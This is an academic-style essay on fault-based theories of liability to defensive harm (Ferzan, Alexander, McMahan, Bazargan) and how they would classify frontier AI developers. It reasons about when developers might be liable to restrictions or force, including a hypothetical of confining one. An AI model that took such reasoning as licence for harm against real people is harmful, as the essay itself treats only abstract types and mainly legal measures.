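# Fault-Based Accounts of Liability to Defensive Harm, Applied to AI Developers

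## What it means to be liable to defensive harm

Most people think it is wrong to injure or kill another person, but most make an exception for someone fighting off an attack. The ethics of defensive harm is the part of moral philosophy that studies whom one may harm to protect oneself or others, how badly, and why. Its central term is *liability*. A person is liable to a particular harm when he has no right against it, so inflicting it does not wrong him. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan and Larry Alexander, American philosophers of law, argue that people become liable only through fault, by being culpable (blameworthy) for a threat to others.

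Some people who build advanced AI say that it could kill enormous numbers of people, which raises the question of what a fault-based account of liability implies about them. Ferzan and Alexander write about gunmen and drivers, and no published work seems to have applied their accounts to AI developers. Any answer must therefore be inferred from premises that Ferzan and Alexander laid down for other cases. It can only concern types of developer, described by what they believe and intend, and is not a judgment about any actual person.

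### What liability removes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) opens with a case called Murder. Attacker, jealous of Victim's success, is trying to kill him, and Victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that Victim may throw it, even though Attacker, like any person, has a right to life. The usual explanation is that Attacker has no right against being killed in these circumstances. His right isn't outweighed, since killing him saves only one life and ends another.

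Attacker loses other protections along with the right. He cannot complain that Victim wronged him, and Victim owes him no compensation if he survives. He also may not fight back. If he could treat the grenade as a fresh assault, a murderer would acquire a right of self-defence simply by starting a murder. Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, calls this the Symmetry Problem. He adds that liability also restricts whom Victim may use force against. Victim may not grab an innocent bystander as a shield, because the bystander is not liable. Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, also concludes that third parties (people not under threat who could step in) may help only the defender, and that a defender may kill as many culpable aggressors as he needs to.

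Philosophers disagree about why Attacker lacks a right against defensive harm. Many say that he forfeits it. Kaila Draper thinks the right never protected people in the middle of committing a murder, so Attacker had nothing to forfeit. Victor Tadros uses "liable" more broadly, for any burden a person has a duty to bear, as taxpayers are liable for their taxes. They all agree that Attacker is liable to defensive harm.

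Liability is always to a particular harm, so we can't say whether someone is liable without specifying the harm. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman is about to slap a guest who has spilled tomato juice on her carpet. The guest may perhaps shove her away, but may not use a flamethrower, even if nothing else would stop the slap. When someone is liable to a harm, inflicting it is still permissible only if it is necessary and does not harm anyone else too severely.

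### Other grounds for harming people

A *lesser-evil justification* overrides a person's right not to be harmed but doesn't remove it. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side-track where it will kill one workman. If she may turn it, that is because five lives are at stake. The workman has done nothing to lose his right, so a slight net gain would not justify killing him, and many people think that the victims of such choices are owed compensation, while some think he may even resist.

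In an example from Robert Nozick, the wind has blown a man down a well, and he will crush the woman at the bottom, who has a ray gun. Jonathan Quong, a philosopher interviewed in Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), denies that the man has forfeited anything, since he has not acted. Quong still thinks she may shoot, because morality permits each of us to weigh our own life somewhat more heavily than an impartial observer would. This *agent-relative permission* belongs to the person under threat, so a stranger watching from the rim cannot appeal to it. The falling man has the same kind of permission and may defend himself against her. Quong limits the permission to removing a threat, so it does not allow someone to use a bystander's body as a shield.

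Being liable to defensive harm also differs from deserving punishment. *Self-Defense* (Thomson 1991) describes a man who has long hated you chasing you around a meadow in a truck while you have an antitank gun. If waving the gun and shouting would stop him, you may not fire, however villainous he is. If desert were what justified firing, it wouldn't matter that shouting would stop him. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) makes the general point that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when no one needs to die, whereas liability alone provides no such reason.

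Liability to defensive harm is also different from *legal liability*. Lawfare, a legal analysis outlet, explains that frontier AI developers may already have to pay damages under tort law if their negligence leads to physical injury. On McMahan's account, tort law distributes the cost of a harm after it has happened, while liability to defence distributes a harm that is still to come. A person can have one kind of liability without the other. McMahan thinks that a careful driver whose car goes out of control through freak bad luck is morally liable to defensive force, yet the same driver would owe nothing in tort for an injury. Damages also require that somebody is left to pay and to collect, so Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes that courts charge developers for uninsurable risks when smaller accidents reveal them.

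### What makes a person liable

There are four main answers.

- **Culpability** (Ferzan and Alexander): a person is liable only if he is blameworthy in connection with the threat.
- **Moral responsibility** (McMahan, Michael Otsuka): it is enough to have freely done something that foreseeably put others at risk, if it now threatens someone unjustly, whether or not anyone could blame the person for doing it.
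- **Moral status** (Quong): a person is liable if he is responsible for a threat to others and, in acting, treats them as if they lacked rights that they in fact have.
- **Causing the threat** (Judith Jarvis Thomson): anyone who will otherwise violate your right not to be killed lacks a right that you not kill him, and this includes a man who is merely falling on you.

Attacker is liable on all four accounts. The accounts differ on people who blamelessly endanger others, and a conscientious AI researcher might be one of them. Such people are least likely to be liable on the culpability account. A developer who is not liable on that account might still be liable on McMahan's, so only someone who already accepts that liability requires fault can conclude from a finding of "no fault" that the developer is not liable.

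### Justification, excuse and the three standpoints

A person is culpable for an act only if he has neither a justification nor an excuse. A justification makes the act permissible, so the engineer who rightly turns the trolley does nothing wrong. An excuse reduces or removes the blame, but the act is still wrong. In Thomson's example, a second truck driver chases you around the same meadow because a villain has injected him with a drug that has made him temporarily crazy. He ought not to run you down, but it isn't his fault that he is trying to. Some excuses are only partial, as when a mugger acts under mild pressure from others.

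Ferzan and Alexander hold that the drugged driver is not liable because he is not culpable. Thomson thinks that you, the defender, are *permitted* to blow up his truck, not merely excused for doing so. On McMahan's reading, Ferzan thinks violence against a morally innocent person is unjustified, even when the defender has an excuse.

Whether an act was wrong depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Derek Parfit distinguished several standards, which *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates with an example. In this example, a woman lets a baby keep a piece of candy that contains a deadly poison. The candy is marked as poisonous to infants, and she has noticed the marking without drawing the obvious conclusion.

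Her act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense, because it would be wrong if she knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense too: the marking gave her decisive reason to believe that the baby was in danger. In the *belief-relative* sense she does nothing wrong, since if things had been as she supposed, she would simply have been kind. Take away the marking, and only the fact-relative wrong remains. (The standards can also point the other way. Someone who knows nothing of the poison and throws the candy in the dirt for fun acts wrongly relative to his beliefs, and saves the child's life.)

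Parfit's belief-relative standard concerns the agent's beliefs about the facts. He has a separate label for acts that the agent believes to be morally wrong. Suppose a man knowingly gives a child poisoned candy because he sincerely believes that nobody under eleven deserves kindness. He still acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense, because he knows the relevant facts and is mistaken only about morality.

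Philosophers dispute which standard governs liability. In *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, Alexander (2013) judges culpability by the agent's own beliefs about the risks, however poorly the evidence supports them. In *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, Strawser (2023) argues that people are liable only when they violate the norms that apply to them given their evidence. On McMahan's responsibility account, whether the threatening act was justified depends on the facts.

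Whether an AI developer acts permissibly can depend on whether her act is judged relative to her beliefs, her evidence or the facts. Suppose she sincerely puts the chance of disaster from her project at one in a million, when the available evidence supports one in a hundred, and the project's benefits would justify the smaller risk but not the larger. She then acts permissibly relative to her beliefs but wrongly relative to her evidence. Nobody can say yet whether she acts permissibly relative to the facts because, as Alexander remarks about a driver who loses control, the actual "risk" of an act is always either zero or 100 percent, and people find out which only afterwards.

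### From the gunman to the AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a person who decides to build, or helps build, the most capable general AI systems. The term covers the executive who approves a training run, the researcher who designs it and the engineer who keeps the machines running. It excludes the company, because the accounts above concern what individuals believe and do. Catastrophic risk is the chance that such a system brings death or ruin to very large numbers of people, with human extinction as the worst case. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies themselves signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

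Defensive harm ranges from mild restrictions to killing. Alexander groups self-defence with other preemptive measures, including restraining orders, preventive detention and gun control laws, all of which restrict or harm people now to prevent something later. For an AI developer, a mild defensive harm would be a law or court order that halts her work against her will. McMahan mostly discusses killing but says that much of his argument extends to lesser harms. However, someone who is liable to such a court order need not be liable to anything worse.

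A person defending herself against AI developers differs in several ways from a man with a grenade coming at him. His attacker's threat is plain to see, whereas *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument that states must regulate AI, grants that there is neither certain evidence nor scientific consensus about the nature of the threat from AI. In one respect this is only a difference of degree, since, as Alexander stresses, every defender acts before the feared act and can never be certain that it will happen. But the difference is very large, and the theory is least developed on this point. Thomson expressly leaves open what one may do when the harm is merely probable. Alexander's *Self-Defense* (2011) complained that almost nothing in a voluminous literature addressed how probable the feared act must be. That literature has since grown, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia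 of Philosophy, most of the debate has still been about what is permissible given the facts.

Attacker also wants Victim dead, whereas a developer normally wants a useful system, and a catastrophe would defeat her purpose. She is more like the drivers in Quong's interview. Quong thinks that a driver who goes far too fast because he is in a hurry to get to a film may be liable if his car swerves toward a pedestrian, but that a careful driver who hits a patch of ice is not. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* would put many AI designers closer to the speeding driver. It argues that people who know they cannot predict what a system will do, and who go ahead despite a grave risk, should bear heightened rather than reduced legal responsibility. That claim does not automatically extend to moral liability. On a fault-based account, one would still have to ask how large each designer thought the risk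 was and what she thought justified taking it.

Attacker also acts alone. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the effects of AI often result from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware. Any one developer may be several steps removed from the harm and have contributed very little to it.

Causal distance from a harm is, by itself, a poor guide to liability. McMahan imagines an official whose specious arguments made it possible to legalise torture, and he thinks this official is liable to proportionate defensive harm even though someone else does the torturing. A murderer's mother, however, is not liable merely because she gave birth to him. Liability for small contributions is harder to judge. In a case called Bathtub, a man holds his victim down and offers $20 to anyone who helps to drown him. 110 helpers each pour in a litre of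 water, though 100 litres would be enough. No single helper changes the outcome, yet it seems that the victim may kill at least one of them if he cannot otherwise escape. Some writers on war resist generalising from this case, and hold that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed for it.

Bathtub resembles a large AI laboratory, where any engineer who resigned would soon be replaced, but only in its causal structure. Each helper in Bathtub joins what he can see is a murder, whereas an engineer who believes her work is safe does not knowingly join anything comparable. If fault is what makes people liable, two engineers writing the same code for the same system can differ in what they are liable to, because one believes the project unjustifiably risks other people's lives and the other does not.

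## Culpable aggression as Ferzan and Alexander define it

If two engineers who write the same code can differ in their liability to defensive harm, a fault-based account has to specify which beliefs and intentions make the difference. Ferzan and Alexander, who often write together, have each published a definition of the *culpable aggressor*. The definitions mostly agree, but they differ on whether the aggressor must have already acted. Ferzan and Alexander also disagree about what others may do to him once his wrongdoing is in the past.

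### Ferzan's conditions

Under Ferzan's 2012 definition, a person can become liable in two ways. He meets condition (1a) if he forms an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and the defender must kill him to avoid being killed. A person who may only look like an attacker meets condition (1b) if he purposefully, knowingly or recklessly does something that he is aware may lead the defender to believe that (1a) is true of him, again without justification or excuse. In either case, Ferzan concludes, the defender does not wrong him by using force intended to repel the perceived attack.

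The mental states come from criminal law. Purpose means aiming at a death, knowledge means being practically certain of one, and recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk of one. Negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice, is not included. An intention to kill recklessly most naturally means an intention to do something that one knows might kill, without a good enough reason, since reckless people generally hope that nobody dies. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, describes the culpable actor more plainly as someone who either intends harm or is willing to risk it unjustifiably. AI developers do not normally aim at deaths, so recklessness is the part of the definition most likely to apply to them.

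Condition (1a) also includes a necessity requirement, because the defender must kill the aggressor or die. Someone whose death would save nobody does not meet it, whatever he intends. An engineer whose employer would replace her within a week therefore does not meet it, even if she is reckless. Condition (1a) also covers only killing. To apply it to a compulsory halt of work, one has to replace both the threatened killing and the defensive killing with other harms, as Ferzan does in her later writing on what the state may do to prevent crimes.

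Since the aggressor has forfeited his right, the defender doesn't have to weigh it against anything. The number of aggressors therefore doesn't matter, third parties may help only the defender, and the defender owes no compensation. By inference, the number of culpable people on an AI project would not count against halting it. But a judge would still have to consider the losses of everyone who hasn't forfeited their rights, including the engineers who think the work is safe and the customers who rely on it.

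### How Ferzan's view changed

The view goes back to Ferzan's *Justifying Self-Defense* (2005). McMahan's reply, *Self-Defense and Culpability* (2005), recounts two cases that Ferzan wanted to distinguish. In one, a woman puts a single bullet in a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. In the other, a man kills someone he takes for a murderer but who is really an actor in a play, holding an unloaded gun. Neither killer was about to be shot, and both made understandable mistakes, yet only the first killing seems justified.

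Ferzan's explanation was that the woman was culpable and the actor was not. She held that an attacker's culpability triggers the right of self-defence, and that the attacker must actually be culpable, not just seem so. If the attacker is culpable, the defender may act on his own beliefs about how likely the harm is, whether force is necessary and how much is proportionate, even if those beliefs are unreasonable. The person who culpably created the emergency then bears the consequences of the defender's mistakes.

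McMahan replied with a case he calls the Vicious Pinch. A woman in a bad mood means to give a man a sharp pinch. He thinks she is trying to kill him, fails to notice that he could walk away, and kills her with a blow meant only to knock her out. Because she was culpable for something, the trigger is present, so he was justified on the 2005 account. McMahan thinks this can't be right, and it is hard to disagree.

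Ferzan's later versions are less exposed to the objection. Condition (1a) requires an intention to kill, which the pincher lacks. Ferzan (2016) goes further in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* by making necessity and proportionality part of forfeiture itself. An aggressor loses only his claim against injuries that the defender knows will prevent a culpable violation of rights, not "the right to life" as such. He loses that claim only towards people who know they must use defensive force. So a man who shoots the aggressor over an old grudge, unaware of the attack, presumably still wrongs him.

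In the 2016 version, people forfeit rights by voluntarily choosing to violate someone else's. This describes a murderer well, but it is less clear how it applies to recklessness, because someone who risks other people's lives may hope, as nearly every AI developer does, to violate nobody's rights.

### Alexander's conditions

Alexander's definition comes from a draft dated April 2013. Alexander published the chapter in 2016, in the same collection as Ferzan's essay on forfeiture.

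In the draft, a culpable aggressor intends a future act that he believes will impose risks of harm on others. The facts as he believes them to be, weighted by how probable he thinks they are, make imposing those risks unjustifiable. He is still culpable if he gets the facts right but mistakenly thinks that imposing the risks is morally justified.

One of Alexander's examples involves a small chance of a terrible outcome, as many worries about AI do. Deborah likes to point guns at people. She puts one bullet in a six-shooter, spins the cylinder, and mixes the gun in a bin with nineteen unloaded guns that look the same. Then she takes one out, aims it at somebody and pulls the trigger. Her victim has a 1 in 120 chance of being shot. Deborah knows this, and knows of nothing that would justify it, so she is a culpable aggressor even though her victim will almost certainly be unharmed. If she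 instead believed that all the guns were toys, her victim would face the same risk, but she would be innocent.

On Alexander's conditions, the quality of a developer's evidence doesn't affect whether she is a culpable aggressor. Two researchers might work on the same model and have the same test results. One has carelessly convinced herself that the model is harmless. The other believes, on flimsy grounds, that it has a 1 in 120 chance of killing millions of people, and carries on because the pay is good. Only the second could be a culpable aggressor. In general, a developer who takes the danger seriously is more exposed to liability than one who dismisses it. Whether she is actually liable depends on her other beliefs, particularly whether she believes in facts that would justify the risk.

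Motives alone cannot make anyone culpable. If a training run is justifiable on the facts as a developer sees them, doing it for the money doesn't make her an aggressor. But if she is culpable on other grounds, her motives affect how culpable she is. So do the size of the harms she thinks she is risking, any threats against her that are too weak to excuse her, and whether she acts on impulse.

The intended act can be helping or shielding another culpable aggressor. Alexander adds that facts unknown to the aggressor can make it unjustified to stop him. Suppose a man means to kill someone on a side-track by turning a trolley onto him, and has no idea that this will save five workers trapped on the main line. He is culpable, but nobody who knows about the five would be justified in stopping him, although the person on the side-track may have an excuse or an agent-relative permission to try. By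 the same reasoning, if a developer recklessly pursues a project that, unknown to her, will prevent something worse, people who know this would not be justified in halting it.

### The rest of the cast

Alexander distinguishes the culpable aggressor from several other types of people. A *culpable person* has already committed a culpable act and has not yet been punished for it. One example is a man who has just tried to shoot you and has run out of ammunition. Alexander thinks he deserves to suffer, but there is no longer an attack for you to stop.

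A *culpable faker* knows that he may look like a culpable aggressor and knows of nothing that would justify giving that impression, like someone who threatens to kill you with a gun he knows is empty. You may treat him as a real attacker until you find out he is faking. This is roughly Ferzan's condition (1b). Alexander adds that a third party who sees through the bluff when you don't may not use deadly force against you to save the faker. Philosophers still disagree about what such a person has lost. In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) discusses bluffers and people whose guns have jammed. He distinguishes losing a right from losing the benefits that usually come with it, such as standing to complain or to claim compensation, so someone could keep the right but lose standing to complain.

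The *anticipated culpable aggressor* has no culpable intention yet but will predictably form one. In Alexander's example, you have had an affair with a man's wife, and he has often said that he would kill anyone who did that. He keeps a gun in his office, where his wife has left a confession on the voicemail. You are watching from a wheelchair as he is about to go in and play it. Your best chance to defend yourself is now, before he has formed the intention to kill you. Alexander doesn't settle whether this man counts as culpable or innocent, but he leans towards innocent because the man has not yet made a culpable choice.

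An *innocent aggressor* is about to impose an unjustified risk without being culpable for it. An example is someone about to make an ordinary call on his mobile phone, unaware that a villain has wired it to a bomb. People can be innocent in this sense because they underestimate the risk, believe in facts that would justify it, act under duress, or are not responsible agents. Many conscientious AI developers would be innocent aggressors of one of the first two kinds if their work were dangerous. Alexander holds that innocent aggressors are not liable, so anyone who uses force against them needs another justification or an excuse.

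There is also the *anticipated innocent aggressor*, who does not yet intend any harm and will be innocent when he attacks. For example, a soldier is walking to his shift at a missile silo, unaware that his country's dictator is about to order a nuclear launch. Years of indoctrination ensure that he will obey.

### Why an intention is enough

Alexander thinks that a person can become a culpable aggressor just by intending to attack, whereas law and everyday thinking usually require an act. In his example, Dinah is picnicking on a cliff where an enormous rock is balanced. She notices dynamite and a detonator that someone else has left behind, and then sees her arch-enemy Victor walking in the valley below. She decides to push the plunger and bring the rock down on him. Alexander holds that this decision makes her a culpable aggressor before she has moved.

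His argument compares her with a second Dinah, who planned the murder at home and carried the dynamite up the cliff herself. The second Dinah is clearly a culpable aggressor as she sits by the plunger. The two women are now in the same position, with the same intention and the same means. They differ only in who carried the dynamite, which doesn't seem to affect whether Victor may be protected from them.

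Alexander and Ferzan hold that someone who intends a culpable act but has not committed it does not yet deserve punishment, because he can still change his mind, but others may permissibly stop him in the meantime.

Alexander drops *imminence*, the traditional rule that one may use force only against an attack that is about to happen. He thinks the time before an attack matters only because it affects how likely the attack is. The longer an attacker has to wait, the more opportunities he has to reconsider and the more things can get in his way. If Deborah is 90 percent likely to go through with it, her victim's risk falls from 1 in 120 to roughly 1 in 130.

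That would remove one obvious difference between a gunman and an AI developer, whose work might take years to hurt anyone. It wouldn't by itself permit early force, because the earlier the moment, the more likely it is that a milder measure would be enough. Alexander also imagines someone who intends to set off an atomic bomb but very probably won't do it, when the only chance to stop him is now. He leaves open whether the small probability that the person acts rules out force, or whether we should just multiply it by the probability and size of the harm. This matters a great deal for AI, where people disagree both about what developers will do and about what would happen if they did it.

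Ferzan has been less willing to do without an act. McMahan noted in 2005 that she sometimes wrote as if an intention, or even a mere willingness, to injure might be enough, but that elsewhere she had endorsed the view that the aggressor must act. Her 2012 condition (1a) mentions only an intention. For the state to intervene, though, she clearly requires an act as well. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011), she bases the state's right to stop a dangerous person on his having begun a course of criminal conduct. She explains in her 2014 paper that the police could easily abuse a power to interfere with people for their intentions alone.

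The defensive harm an AI developer is most likely to face is a government restriction. Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Danger*, argue that dangerous people who are responsible for their actions can become liable to restrictions on their liberty in the same way that a culpable aggressor becomes liable to defensive force. In Ferzan's 2014 version, a fact-finder would have to establish that the person has a culpable state of mind, has acted on it and plans to complete the crime. An agency would then supervise him to prevent that crime, review the case at set times, and end the supervision once he no longer intended to commit it. She tentatively favours proof beyond reasonable doubt. An AI developer's intentions would be hard to prove to that standard, although company emails and minutes might help.

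### Past wrongdoers and provocateurs

Alexander and Ferzan disagree most clearly about culpable people whose attacks are over. Suppose the man who has run out of bullets is standing next to you when a second murderer throws a spear. Alexander believes that you may pull the man in front of you, provided he suffers no more than he already deserves. Whether he had attacked you or someone else doesn't matter to Alexander, because the justification is that he deserves to suffer. Ferzan disagrees, and would allow at most that you might have an excuse or an agent-relative permission, which a third party could not share. Alexander admits in his conclusion that he is inclined to his view but not fully convinced of it.

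McMahan had raised a similar case against Ferzan in 2005. A woman is trying to shoot you, but you have secretly loaded her gun with blanks. An unconnected sniper is also aiming at you from a basement window, and you can save yourself only by shooting the woman so that she falls in front of the window. She is highly culpable and shooting her is necessary, so the 2005 account seems to permit it. But if her failed attempt makes it permissible to use her as a shield, it is unclear why an attempt she made last year would not, or why a passer-by could not be used the same way because he told his wife cruel lies. McMahan is inclined to think you may shoot the woman, and says he does not know where to draw the line. Ferzan's 2012 wording seems to avoid the problem by covering only force intended to repel the aggressor's own perceived attack.

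Ferzan and Alexander also seem to disagree about people who provoke attacks on purpose. In *Causing the Conditions of One’s Defense* (2011), Alexander discusses Charles Bronson's character in the film *Death Wish*, who walks through Central Park at night hoping that muggers will attack him so that he can shoot them. Alexander thinks the character is justified in shooting them when they attack, because even if he is culpable, he is less culpable than they are. Alexander notes that Ferzan appears to disagree.

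Alexander judges a person separately each time he acts. If Alice blows up a dam to flood Ben's farm, and the water will drown a whole town unless she diverts it onto the farm, she is plainly right to divert it. She is still culpable for blowing up the dam. AI developers sometimes say that they must build powerful systems because others will do so anyway. If a developer helped to start that race, we would use Alexander's method to judge her part in starting it separately from what she is doing now, and the two judgments could differ.

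### From planning a training run to having released a model

How AI developers fit into these categories must be inferred from the two definitions. Suppose the head of a laboratory has decided on a training run that she believes poses an unjustifiable risk to other people's lives. On Alexander's definition, she is a culpable aggressor as soon as she decides. Under Ferzan's 2014 conditions, the state would have to wait for an act that furthers the plan, such as ordering the chips. If she has not decided on the run but would obviously approve it as soon as a rival pulled ahead, she is only an anticipated culpable aggressor, and Alexander leans towards treating her as innocent.

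Whether the developer is a culpable aggressor depends largely on what exactly she has decided to do. Alexander's definition concerns the facts she expects to hold when she acts. If she means to release the model only after it passes tests she trusts, she intends a release she believes will be safe. Training the model could still be the culpable act if she thinks the model might do serious damage before anyone has tested it.

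Once the run has started, the head has acted on her intention, and the difference between Alexander and Ferzan largely disappears. An engineer who knows that the head considers the risk unjustifiable, sees the facts the same way, and intends to help anyway is also a culpable aggressor, because the definition covers helping. A colleague who believes the run is safe is at worst an innocent aggressor. Beliefs can also change during a run that lasts for weeks. A developer who sincerely believes the model is harmless when she starts the run does nothing culpable by starting it, but she might act culpably if she continues after seeing alarming results.

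Releasing the model is the nearest equivalent to pulling a trigger. If the developer planned it all along, the release does not change her status, which on Alexander's account she acquired when she made the decision. It does change the probability that she will carry out her plan, and so the risk to other people. A developer could also be a culpable faker at this point, if she knew that her model was harmless but hinted, for publicity, that she was about to release something that might kill people. She might then be liable to an emergency order delaying the release until regulators discovered the truth. A developer who honestly warns that her own product is dangerous is not faking, though she may be telling regulators that she meets the first of Alexander's conditions.

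After the release, her status depends largely on whether she can still withdraw the model. If it runs on her company's servers, she makes a new decision each day she keeps it running, and she can be a culpable aggressor for as long as she intends to continue, even if she released it innocently and learned of the danger only later. If she has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, she may have nothing left to stop doing. She is then at most a culpable person. Alexander would let others use her as a means of limiting the damage, for example by forcing her to work on containing it, up to the amount of suffering she deserves. Ferzan would not accept her past wrongdoing as a justification for that.

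Alexander thinks that Alice, having put the town in danger by breaching the dam, arguably had a duty to rescue it, and that standing by would have been an omission even more culpable than the breach. Similarly, a developer who released a dangerous model may still have a duty to help contain it, and might be culpable for refusing. But Alexander defines a culpable aggressor as someone who intends an *act*, and he does not say whether an intended refusal would make the developer a culpable aggressor again.

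## Why only the culpable? The argument and its strongest counterexamples

Ferzan and Alexander agree that innocent aggressors are not liable to defensive harm. So if a stranger is about to kill you by accident, and nobody could blame him for it, he still has every right that you have. Many people find this hard to believe. We can reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows:

1. If one person is liable to harm and another is not, some moral difference between them must explain why.
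2. Bad luck is not a moral difference.
3. Someone who blamelessly threatens another person differs from his victim only in luck.
4. So he is not liable, and he keeps his right not to be harmed.

Most philosophers in this debate accept that liability requires a moral difference, but Thomson counts even a falling man as liable. McMahan answers that a falling man can harm the person below but cannot wrong her, any more than a boulder could, because he isn't choosing to do anything.

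Luck also helps determine who becomes culpable. Dinah, on her cliff, would not be a culpable aggressor if nobody had left dynamite there. Ferzan and Alexander can still maintain that luck never makes anyone liable without a bad choice of their own. Christie (2022), who defends the culpability view in *Mortal Mistakes*, counts this in the view's favour because it gives people a good deal of control over whether they become liable.

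McMahan thinks luck can matter more than this. He imagines two equally careful drivers, one of whom loses control and heads for the other. Both chose to impose the same risk, but he thinks most people would say that only the driver who has lost control is liable. If they are right, luck alone can make one person liable and another not. In most of the disputed cases, though, the argument is about whether the blameless threatener and his victim differ only in luck.

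### The careful driver and the rigged phone

In McMahan's example, a careful driver keeps his car in good repair and stays alert, but freak circumstances make it veer towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he chose, for his own ends, to set a heavy machine moving, knowing there was a tiny risk of losing control of it. The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, but only the driver chose to put others at risk.

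McMahan admits that this difference is slight. It settles the matter only because one of them must bear the whole harm. If the pedestrian could stop the car by injuring the driver and accepting a minor injury herself, she might have to do that instead of killing him. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, describes the driver as having taken a moral gamble. He risked other people's safety for his own benefit, so he should bear the harm if they are unlucky.

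McMahan contrasts the driver with the man whose phone a villain has wired to a bomb. That man acts freely, and his call will kill someone. McMahan had earlier assumed that anyone who causes harm by a voluntary act is at least slightly responsible for it, but he changed his mind because of this case. Using a phone isn't the kind of activity that puts people at risk, so the man could not have foreseen the harm and isn't liable.

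On McMahan's account, a driver's reasons for being on the road do not seem to affect liability. An ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control is liable too, because reaching the accident would not justify knowingly killing a pedestrian on the way. McMahan finds this less intuitive, but he sees no principled way to draw a line between the ambulance driver, a parent taking a child to the doctor, and a philosopher on his way to a colloquium.

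Suppose a developer has tested her system thoroughly, has good evidence that the remaining risk is small, and reasonably believes that the benefits justify it. But the system will kill people if she launches it, because of a coincidence that no test would have revealed. Someone who has discovered this can stop her only by locking her in a room for a day.

Ferzan and Alexander would class her as an innocent aggressor, so she would keep her right not to be locked up. On McMahan's account, her liability depends on whether building frontier AI is a risky kind of activity. Leading developers say it is, so she resembles the driver much more than the man with the phone, and she is probably liable. A good aim, such as curing diseases, would not exempt her, just as it does not exempt the ambulance driver. A programmer whose calendar app set off the same disaster through the same sort of coincidence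 would not be liable.

### Who is putting whom at risk?

Alexander replies that McMahan has described only one side of the risk. If the pedestrian carries a device for blowing up cars that veer towards her, and is prepared to use it, she imposes a foreseeable risk on innocent drivers by walking near the road. Alexander credits Ferzan with a sharper version, in which the pedestrian plants mines along the roadside to destroy any car that would otherwise hit her. It is then much less obvious who is endangering whom.

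The mines hurt only drivers who would otherwise have killed her, but this difference helps McMahan only if those drivers have already lost their right not to be blown up. If they have kept it, the mines threaten innocent people, just as the cars do. So we can't decide who is liable just by asking who imposed the risk, because how we describe the pedestrian's mines depends partly on what we already think about the drivers' rights. I think this weakens McMahan's argument without refuting it. He can still say that an ordinary pedestrian, who carries no explosives, has chosen nothing comparable to driving.

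Alexander also denies that the phone and the car are different in kind. Using *this* phone is extremely risky, but its owner doesn't know that, just as the driver doesn't know how risky his trip is. Anyone who owns a phone can imagine that it has been rigged, and an undercover agent inside a terrorist cell might think the danger quite substantial. Drivers usually estimate a higher risk than phone users do, but in both cases the estimate is low enough that the person isn't culpable.

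Another reply to McMahan is that the pedestrian also took a risk by walking near traffic. Bazargan answers with the case of a driver passing through a poor village where cars hardly ever appear. With many villagers and only one car, the chance that the driver hits *somebody* is far higher than the chance that any given villager is hit. The driver's risk can therefore be large enough to matter morally when each villager's is not. The example doesn't answer the argument about mines, since the villagers haven't laid any. But AI development looks more like the village than like a busy street. A few thousand people build the most capable systems, and nearly everyone else is exposed to what those systems do without having chosen anything like walking near traffic.

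How risky an activity seems also depends on how we describe it. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, points out that driving in general carries a real chance of killing someone, but there is a negligible chance that a careful driver in a sound car will hit a child in a front yard after an unforeseen mechanical failure. Bazargan thinks such a narrow description leaves out too many of the ways safe driving can go wrong. Our developer might similarly say the chance of this particular coincidence was almost nil, but Bazargan would presumably ask about the chance of any disaster from systems like hers, which is larger and much harder to estimate.

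Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, looks for a principled distinction between the driver and a homeowner who, by an extraordinary coincidence, will kill his neighbour by switching on a light. Foreseeability does not separate the two cases if it means that the harm would come as no surprise, since neither could foresee it, or if it means only that the harm was conceivable, since both could. Burri suggests that an activity is foreseeably risky if people may engage in it only when they take certain precautions. Drivers must have training and adjust their speed to the weather, but nobody has comparable duties when switching on a light. Frontier AI developers surely ought to take precautions, so Burri's test would group our developer with the driver.

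That helps McMahan, but Burri rejects his reason for holding the driver liable. McMahan and those who agree with him argue that it is fair for people to bear the consequences of their voluntary choices. According to Burri, this is fair only if people know what consequences their choices may have, they have real equality of opportunity when they choose, and there are separate moral reasons for attaching those particular consequences to the choice. Yet we don't usually think that a murderer's liability depends on whether he lives in a just society. Burri concludes that if liability works the same way in just and unjust societies, it plausibly rests on culpability.

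McMahan doesn't claim that the driver proves his view. He thinks most people's intuitions about the driver are weak or doubtful, and that we need a theory to work out what to think about such cases. This seems right to me, and it means the driver can't count for much against Ferzan and Alexander either.

### Bazargan's defence of liability without culpability

Bazargan agrees with McMahan that blameless people can be liable, but thinks that the amount of harm they are liable to should depend on how responsible they are. For illustration, Bazargan supposes that someone like the careful driver is between 5 and 10 percent responsible for the threat he poses. If he is 5 percent responsible for threatening a death, he is liable to no more than a fully responsible person would be for threatening a harm 5 percent as bad as death, perhaps a broken wrist. So he is not liable to be killed. (Bazargan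 thinks that killing him can still be justified as the lesser evil, which is a different matter.)

Being locked in a room for a day is plausibly within that limit. Bazargan's account would therefore make our developer liable to it even if her system threatened only one person.

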